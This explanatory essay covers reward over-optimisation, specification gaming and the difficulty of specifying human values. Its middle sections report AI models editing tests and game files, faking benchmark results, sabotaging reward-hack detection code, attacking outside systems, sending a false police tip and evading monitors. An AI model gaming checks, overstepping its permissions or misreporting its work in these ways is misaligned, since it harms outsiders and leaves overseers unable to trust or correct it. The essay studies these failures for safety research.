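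The size of the chatbot had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a higher score. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores, so a larger model need not over-optimise more. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents often exploit faulty rewards, because the two chatbots had the same kind of training and neither seems to have found a new kind of strategy.

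The gold model also makes the experiment easier than the real problem, because its judgements are consistent and its score is correct by definition. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and the experiment does not measure the resulting error. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warned that their curves might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

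### Larger reward models, ensembles and rubrics

Later work provides stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for any remedy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same pattern appears even when developers train a chatbot directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of preference data, so developers can't use those results to calculate how many more judgements they need.

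*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the evidence on the effects of model size. Larger reward models give higher gold scores, and when chatbots were trained directly on preferences, one with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. But the finding that chatbot size matters little is still based on only two sizes, tested by Gao and colleagues, and both are far smaller than today's leading models.

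A reward model can also do better in tests without being a better target for optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research on reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models consistently beat reward models that don't on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers optimised a chatbot against them. Unlike validation tasks, which contain ordinary answers, optimisation searches for the answers a reward model gets wrong.

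Another approach is to train an ensemble of reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents this as a practical way to account for uncertainty. It helps less when the models make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, a score of 4 implied an expected value of 2. If four models have independent errors, an average score of 4 implies an expected value of 3.2. If half the variance of each error is common to all of them, the expected value is only about 2.5, and adding more models cannot raise it above 2.7. Reward models trained on similar human judgements probably share many errors. For example, raters tend to prefer long answers, and reward models can learn this preference.

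Developers can also retrain the reward model as the chatbot changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

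*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows what can happen when the reward model isn't updated. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the chatbot kept apologising until its training collapsed. The researchers propose continually updating the reward model with information from the chatbot's internal activity, which looked noticeably different when the chatbot was over-optimising.

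More recently, developers have used rubrics, written lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. A rubric is easier to read than a reward model, so people can see what they are asking for. But *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains that the criteria are ambiguous and that a chatbot can learn to satisfy their wording while missing their meaning. A criterion such as "mentions the risks of the treatment" might reward a sentence saying only that the treatment has risks.

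The language model that applies the rubric can make mistakes too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which chatbots learned to add long evaluations of their own answers, which fooled the model checking them. The researchers then added criteria against such tricks. The chatbots' behavior resembles adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues did not expect from their models in 2022, though a chatbot can learn this behavior through trial and error without planning to deceive.

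*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall with rubric rewards when it tested chatbots on tasks unlike those in training. It proposes randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each training step, so that the chatbot is not always optimising against the same rubric. This makes it harder to exploit one badly worded criterion, but a fault shared by all the criteria would remain. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts, and the two methods could be combined.

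Developers can also look directly for unwanted incentives in a reward model. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, compare a chatbot's answers at successive stages of training. A second language model proposes plain-language descriptions of what is changing, such as "answers become more concise". The method keeps the description that best explains the reward not yet accounted for, then repeats the process. With popular open reward models, the resulting descriptions accounted for more than 90 per cent of the reward's behaviour. In a safety case study, the method revealed that training was also making a chatbot more willing to discuss illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected. Developers can correct the unwanted incentives they find this way, but an optimiser can still exploit any part of the reward that the descriptions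 don't explain.

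## Trained systems that met the stated task and missed its purpose

Trained systems have often improved their score without solving the problem, as the delegates' machine might do with its buoys. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define such gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Researchers call it reward hacking when the score is a training reward, and many now use that name for any kind of cheating on a task. A side effect, such as the loss of oxygen in Russell's story, differs from gaming because it can occur even when the system achieves the task's purpose.

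*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents separate tests for side effects and reward gaming in small simulated grid worlds. In the side-effects test, a box blocks the agent's way, and the quickest route to its goal pushes the box into a corner where nobody can get it out again. In one of the gaming tests, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and it can step onto a square that makes them all look watered while the plants dry out. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, for how well it did what they wanted. Outside such simulations there is rarely a second score, so people have to check the results themselves.

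A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. Penalising an agent for changing the world might save the box, but it could encourage gaming, because pretending to water a tomato changes the world less than watering it.

### The boat race and other early cases

The best-known case is an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course and get nothing directly for moving towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers assumed the score would still reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

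A bonus for finishing might not have fixed this. If each target earned one point and finishing earned 100, a boat circling three targets would, on its 34th lap, outscore one that headed straight for the finish.

A better repair already existed. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward progress safely. Let $\Phi(s)$ be how far along the course the boat is in state $s$. For each move from $s$ to $s'$, the designers add the reward

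$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 1, a boat that advances ten metres gains ten points and loses them again if it drifts back, so a lap of the lagoon earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which policy is best. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the circling to rewards for the targets that did not have this form. The repair still depends on the main reward, here the one for finishing, being right.

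In another experiment, researchers trained a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. If the blocks are the same size, the bottom face of an overturned block is about as high as that of a stacked one, so both outcomes receive about the same reward, and overturning is much easier to learn. The missing requirements are obvious in hindsight. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

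Human judgement did not prevent gaming either. When people rated whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the object. In a different project, a simulated robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a fault in the simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem was a wrong assumption about the surroundings, which designers could also make outside a simulator. They imagine a system for managing real traffic whose designers assume, perhaps without noticing, that the road network's software has no security flaws.

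Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, from existing lists and from other researchers' contributions. The collection shows that gaming occurs with many kinds of agent and many kinds of reward. It can't be used to estimate how often gaming occurs, because people submit the surprising cases and nobody records the ordinary ones. Unexpected solutions can also be good. AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised experts, and it helped to win the game, as its designers intended. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to separate such solutions from gaming, so somebody has to judge them by knowing what the task was for.

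### Language models that cheat on tests

Later cases involve language models, which developers now often train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In February 2025, TIME reported on an experiment by Palisade Research, which asked seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. The instruction didn't include the rules of chess, which most people would also have left out. While losing one game, OpenAI's o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". It then altered the file that recorded the positions of the pieces, and Stockfish resigned.

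METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found more elaborate cheating in programming tasks, mainly by OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast program for a calculation, o3 wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring system had already worked out and interfered with the timing, so it seemed to run almost instantly. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, in at least 30 per cent of runs, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run.

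METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program there, which made the score easier to fake and perhaps made o3 more likely to try. The tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different. A single cheating rate for o3 would therefore mean little.

Even the count for a given task is uncertain. METR looked for cheating in two ways: staff inspected suspiciously high scores, and a second language model read through the runs. In runs by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, staff found three cases and the language model found four, with two cases in common. If the two methods missed cases independently, a formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations from two surveys gives an estimate of $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$ cases, one more than the five found. The real number was probably higher, because both methods are likely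 to miss subtle cases.

METR also paid people to do the tasks, with a bonus for high scores. It knows of only one person who cheated the way the models did, although people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. People mostly understood the same wording, so it is harder to blame the wording alone for the models' cheating.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

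It is often hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by giving models tasks that they cannot pass honestly. The tasks are existing programming problems, each with a written description and automatic tests that were altered to contradict it. In one problem, the right answer for a certain input was 2, but the altered test required 3. The instructions told the model to follow the description, and to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions.

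For the larger software projects, the researchers checked that both the original correct solution and the unchanged code failed the altered tests. They discarded any task where either one passed, which removed 8.8 per cent of the tasks with one altered answer and 3.4 per cent of those with a contradictory test added.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the larger tasks with one altered answer but only 2.9 per cent of the short, self-contained problems altered in the same way. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote programs that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass, or that made any comparison evaluate as equal. More capable models generally cheated more, but Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

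A model that passes a test with an altered answer might have an innocent reason, because in real projects the test is sometimes right and the description out of date. That excuse doesn't apply when two tests require different answers to the same question, yet GPT-5 still cheated on 54 per cent of the larger tasks with contradictory tests. These percentages don't measure how often a model will cheat on ordinary work, most of which has an honest solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer to ordinary work by using long tasks that contain natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check.

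METR tested o3 on one task, running each version 20 times, and found that telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference to how often it cheated. Unlike a ban on killing fish, an instruction not to cheat doesn't require anyone to foresee each bad plan. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of the 20 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent, and METR thinks the model could probably tell that the story was contrived.

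Other tests give mixed results. Zhong and colleagues compared looser and stricter instructions. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, gives rates of cheating on impossible tasks with and without an instruction not to cheat.

| Test | Model | Cheating with looser or no instruction | Cheating with stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems, contradictory tests | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
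| Larger projects, contradictory tests | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Larger projects, contradictory tests | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Anthropic's impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Anthropic's impossible coding tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Anthropic's impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 31.6% |
| Anthropic's impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

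The same kind of sentence almost eliminated cheating in one test and may have increased it in another. A developer who tried it only on short problems would be far too confident that it prevents cheating.

Letting models end a task by asking for a human worked better, at least for some of those Zhong and colleagues tested. GPT-5's cheating on the larger contradictory tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. An objective that counts only passed tests gives no credit for honest failure, so a model trained to score well has little reason to stop. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated attempts raised the pass rate on the unaltered projects from 80 to 83 per cent, but it also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

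Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on tasks that could be done honestly. Giving them read-only access to the tests preserved their performance on those tasks and stopped the models that cheated by editing the tests, but not those that cheated in other ways.

### Comparing models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of how AI agents behave. Its test of reward hacking has 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently do a great deal to reduce this kind of cheating, since the rates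 differ so widely between their models.

If an agent had the same 0.8 per cent chance of cheating at each of 100 similar opportunities, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once. Gray Swan makes a similar point in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, noting that agents get such opportunities many times a day.

But cheating may not be spread evenly. With 25 equally weighted scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would have a rate of 4 per cent, close to Claude's figure. METR found a similar pattern in o3, which cheated rarely on most tasks and always on one. The risk to a user would then depend on how often they gave the agent that kind of task, and an agent given nothing else would be useless.

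CheatBench, a comparison by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives very different numbers. It put Claude Opus 5.5 at 11 per cent, Muse Spark 1.3 next at 39, and Grok at 78, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Claude and Grok rank in the same order in both tests, which is some evidence of a real difference between them, but the percentages depend on what the testers count as cheating and how strongly the scenarios encourage it.

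Cheating scores also depend on what the testers catch, so a low score can mean that a model cheats rarely or that it cheats in ways the testers miss. In cybersecurity tests by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), every leading model tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to, The Decoder reported. AISI used a language model to find the cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to detect cheating, the models caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on larger projects.

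The trend over time is hard to read for the same reason. In September, Rogero (2026) concluded in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic then did well on Gray Swan's test. These findings can both be true, since Rogero wrote before some of those models came out and a model can cheat less often but more skilfully. AISI warns that cheating could do more harm even if its rate stays constant, because more capable models may find more damaging cheats that are harder to detect.

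### A faulty reward and what a model learns from it

OpenAI trained the boat on the same score it exploited, so the fault was in the reward. But o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. It had learned its behavior elsewhere, and METR infers that cheating had earned reward during training.

In a METR task about programming contests, o3 often assumed that it could access stored answers and wrote code to read them, but there were none. The attempt couldn't have raised its score, so a loophole in METR's scoring doesn't explain it. METR counted these runs as reward hacking, but acknowledged that it isn't clear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating.

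For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where they knew those cheats would work. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to behave badly in situations where nobody had rewarded it for doing so. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs.

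Rewarding cheating in training was a specification failure. But training never rewarded sabotage, so the model also seems to have misgeneralised, learning something broader than the cheats themselves.

As a remedy, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It went on cheating, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward was the same with or without this message, so the reward alone can't have determined what the model learned. Ordinary safety training on conversations helped less, because the model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some longer tasks.

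The experiment shows one way a small specification error could lead to a larger one. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks where those cheats were possible.

Developers can respond by fixing the scoring or by penalizing the cheating they detect. METR prefers fixing the scoring, because penalties also reward cheating that is too subtle to detect. If blatant cheating disappeared from the tests, METR would want to investigate further before concluding that the problem was gone.

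### Harm to outsiders

Cheating on a programming test mostly harms the person who wanted the program. A few incidents in 2026 come closer to the ocean thought experiment, in which the harm falls on everyone else.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that required them to find hidden information on a practice machine. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to it. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, copied its user data in bulk and deleted some records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified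 them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after trying and failing to abort its task. Other companies have disclosed similar incidents.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, and no attempt to hide what they had done. That is close to the first premise of the ocean argument, in which a machine pursues the stated objective and nothing else. But these models attacked outsiders as a way of completing the task, while the catalyst uses up the oxygen as a side effect. In that respect the models are more like Russell's climate system, which removes people to reduce emissions.

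The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model could attack or where it could search. To test how much this mattered, Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack on the real company, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so a fuller specification would probably have helped. When Mythos 5 saw clearer signs that the outsiders were real, it mentioned possible harm more often but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence became unambiguous.

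Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation, but better evidence changed the behaviour less than expected if a false belief had been the whole cause. Anthropic looked for the source of the tendency in training and found no single cause. Such reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding it.

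Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

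Anthropic first searched about 141,000 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three such incidents, or one in 47,000. That search missed some runs, including those of the fourth incident. A second search covered 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, but most of those records offered no opportunity for such an incident. The exercises were also unusual because the model was told to attack something and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products. The faulty connection does not explain all such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online although the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

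Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some milder cases from more ordinary work, in which models submitted real forms, used a flaw in a server, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or a token. Anthropic considers the harm minimal. In most of the cases, a model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

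In one case, a university's public analysis tool failed, and Claude Mythos Preview finished its calculations by exploiting a flaw in the university's server. Krakovna and colleagues had worried about this sort of assumption six years earlier, in their traffic example. This case is also the closest of these to a pure side effect, since the model did the calculations and the slight harm fell on the university.

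Another case resembles that of the fish and the seaweed. While carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 came to one about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip about somebody seen nearby. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. In a separate test, the instructions told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A longer list of prohibitions might have prevented the false tip, but it wouldn't have prevented those submissions.

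The police system marked the tip as spam, so the tip didn't damage the investigation. But Haiku 4.5 sent it on 18 July and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, a delay the police department called "unacceptable". The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and was discovered in August. Although people noticed these cases late, they could limit the harm because it was small and mostly reversible.

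Better monitoring would help. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception, and in five of them the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch behaviour like that in its September incidents. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too.

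## Why human preferences are hard to write down

Even careful people leave things out when they set an objective, and the ocean argument assumes that they always will. Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions, for example, didn't mention submitting forms. People care about more things than they can list, and they can't foresee every case. Their behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they want, they change their minds, and they disagree with one another. These difficulties are separate, so solving one may not help with the others.

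### Too many values to list

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a wheelchair user whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. The user has an Outcome Pump, a device with a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. It doesn't take instructions in English, so the user shows it a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. The device also avoids almost any future in which the user presses a regret button, but a burning beam kills the user before they can press the button.

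If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user could add that she must survive, but would also want her unhurt and not terrified. Yudkowsky then asks what may be sacrificed to rescue her. The family dog's life seems acceptable, but what about a convicted murderer's, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue? Nobody can tell in advance which of these values a plan will affect, so he concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

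He accepts that a finite description of human values exists, but thinks it would be very long. How long depends heavily on how the values interact. If 20 yes-or-no considerations bear on a rescue and each adds or subtracts a fixed amount, 20 numbers describe them all. If the considerations also interact in pairs, there are 190 pairs to describe as well. If every combination needs its own judgement, there are more than a million judgements. Real preferences probably lie in between. For example, breaking down a door is vandalism unless somebody is trapped behind it, but the colour of the door makes no difference.

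Preferences can also depend on the past. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a reward function that scores each moment separately can't easily express the wish to keep a promise. Handing a neighbour £50 may be right only because of a promise made last week, so the description of the present that the function scores has to include that promise.

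Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong for a pump that optimises only weakly. Suppose that without the pump the mother has a 30 per cent chance of a safe rescue, a 3 per cent chance of falling from a window, and a one in ten million chance of being thrown out of the building by an explosion. A pump that requires only that she be outside leaves the relative odds of these three unchanged, so it raises her chance of a safe rescue to about 91 per cent. The explosion would become more likely than the rescue only if the user's settings favoured it by more than three million to one, which is possible if every extra metre of distance earns a large reward. But the short wish also depends on help being near. If the chance of rescue is only one in a thousand, the same pump will almost certainly result in her falling from the window.

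Short objectives can also work for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is often adequate for buying groceries or planning a trip, because people will trade price against quality in those tasks and a system with limited powers can't do much damage outside them.

In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky explained that the story is about how much an objective has to contain and was never meant to show that a superintelligent machine couldn't predict what people want.

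### Cases nobody foresaw

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's objective to such a contract. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models. A complete contract would give the right score to every possible answer to every possible request. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{400}$ possible requests of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but nobody could score every answer to the rest.

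Incomplete contracts between people work fairly well because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a firm agrees to clear a house and take everything in it to the dump, and the workers find a tin of old banknotes under the floorboards. The contract covers the tin, but most workers would phone the owner. If they threw it away or kept it, a court might well side with the owner. A machine that has only the contract's wording would throw the tin away.

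A longer list of the owner's values might not have helped, because she had no view about the tin until she heard of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed studying how to build AI that interprets an instruction in light of the laws and norms around it, as people do.

Today's language models have read a lot of law and etiquette, and many would probably ask about the tin. This is a good reason to expect fewer absurd results in familiar situations. Their reading helps less where no custom exists, as with a new catalyst that nobody has thought to regulate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could then follow the norms people would have agreed to if they had discussed the matter, but to work out those norms, it has to know what people want.

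### What behaviour reveals

A machine could try to learn what people want by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, it looks for a reward function that would explain their behaviour. This is difficult because people make mistakes. In Russell's example, someone loses at chess after a bad move, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

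Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns, a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$ that turns it into actions. Suppose a man's food diary has two lines:

- Noon: salad.
- Midnight: cake.

At least four explanations fit.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To be healthy | Sensibly at noon, impulsively at midnight |
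| Salad at noon and cake at midnight | He takes what he wants most |
| To avoid salad at noon and cake at midnight | He takes what he wants least |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit |

Most people would find it plausible that he chooses for his health and absurd that he takes what he wants least, but all four explanations predict the same meals. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what he would do in every situation, so watching him for longer wouldn't help it choose between the explanations.

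When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The last three explanations in the table add only a few instructions to this description. The explanation about health also has to specify how impulsive he is, at what hours and with which foods, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments.

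A separate argument doesn't need the conjecture. Define the reversed planner $-p$ as the one that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. The reversed explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs. However short the true explanation is, one with exactly the opposite preferences is about as short. This does depend on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true explanation took a single character, but reversing a sign is easy in any ordinary language.

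Without further assumptions, a machine can do little better than guess. If the man's rewards for cake and salad can each be anywhere from −1 to 1, serving the wrong one can leave him 2 points worse off. Tossing a coin limits his expected loss to 1 point, and no other rule guarantees a smaller one.

It helps to assume that people are roughly rational but make random errors. A common version makes the probability of a choice $c$ proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$, where $U$ is utility and a larger $\beta$ means fewer errors. Any positive $\beta$ rules out the possibility that the man consistently takes what he wants least. But if $\beta$ is 1 and he chooses cake over salad on nine nights out of ten, the model implies that cake is worth about 2.2 points of utility more to him at midnight, even though the choice is a regular lapse rather than a strong preference.

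Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make good use of limited time and attention. A system could then give more weight to choices made after longer thought, which might favour the salad. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. A machine could also rely on the man's statement that he wants to eat less cake. This too is an assumption, and a slightly shaky one, because people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

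People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. Their result therefore doesn't make inference hopeless. One modest assumption is enough to rule out the possibility that a person always acts against their own wishes, but it takes many more to tell which habits that person would be glad to lose.

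### Preferences that change

Even a correct inference about what someone wants may go out of date. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget those instructions and order fast food, and the assistant has to decide whether to follow her original instructions or her new ones.

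A system may also change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. In another of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He would rate the first theory at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at 100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0 and the system adds up his ratings as he gives them. Showing him conspiracy theories scores a total of 0 after two rounds and 100 after three, so a system that plans at least three rounds ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that maximise engagement over time have a similar incentive.

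Using only Bob's initial preferences would not solve the problem. If he was a believer at the start, the system would try to keep him one, and would push him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and found a flaw in each.

| Preferences that count | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing them |
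| Those the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those the person starts with | Can lock them in |
| Those the person would have had without the machine | Gives no credit for helping the person improve on them |
| Current ones, if the machine leaves their development unchanged | May allow little besides doing nothing |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
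| One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All those the person could come to have, which must all find the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

A system that acts on the preferences a person starts with can make that person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that served his original ambition would make him a poet and encourage him to remain one.

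Teachers and therapists are supposed to influence people, so forbidding all influence would be a mistake. A child who dreads her first swimming lesson and later loves swimming could produce the same numbers as Bob, and few parents would object. The mathematics doesn't determine which changes are legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that if people form their preferences partly by using a system, high satisfaction could mean that the system respects their choices or that it has shaped them.

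Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without having a general theory of how to do it. But a friend usually can't try thousands of ways of changing someone's mind and keep the most effective one.

### Many people

A machine that affects many people also needs some way to combine their preferences. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, the combination can take only one form. Each person, and the machine, must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Everyone must have the same beliefs about what is likely to happen, and whenever all of them prefer one prospect to another, the machine must prefer it too. Its utility function is then a weighted sum of theirs:

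$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

Harsanyi argued for equal weights because he thought a fair judge should imagine being equally likely to be any of the people. But equal weights mean little without a common scale. Suppose the climate conference can protect either a fishing ground or a reef. A fisherman scores them 1 and 0, and a coral scientist scores them 0 and 1, so the two projects tie. Multiplying the scientist's scores by ten describes the same preferences but makes the reef win, so somebody has to judge how much each of them stands to lose.

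Rankings avoid the need for a common scale, but combining them by majority vote can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose one delegate ranks the reef first, then the fishing ground, then carbon storage. A second ranks the fishing ground first, then carbon storage, then the reef. A third ranks carbon storage first, then the reef, then the fishing ground. Two of the three prefer the reef to the fishing ground, two prefer the fishing ground to carbon storage, and two prefer carbon storage to the reef, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

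In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules can't escape such problems entirely. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective one while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how its members rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

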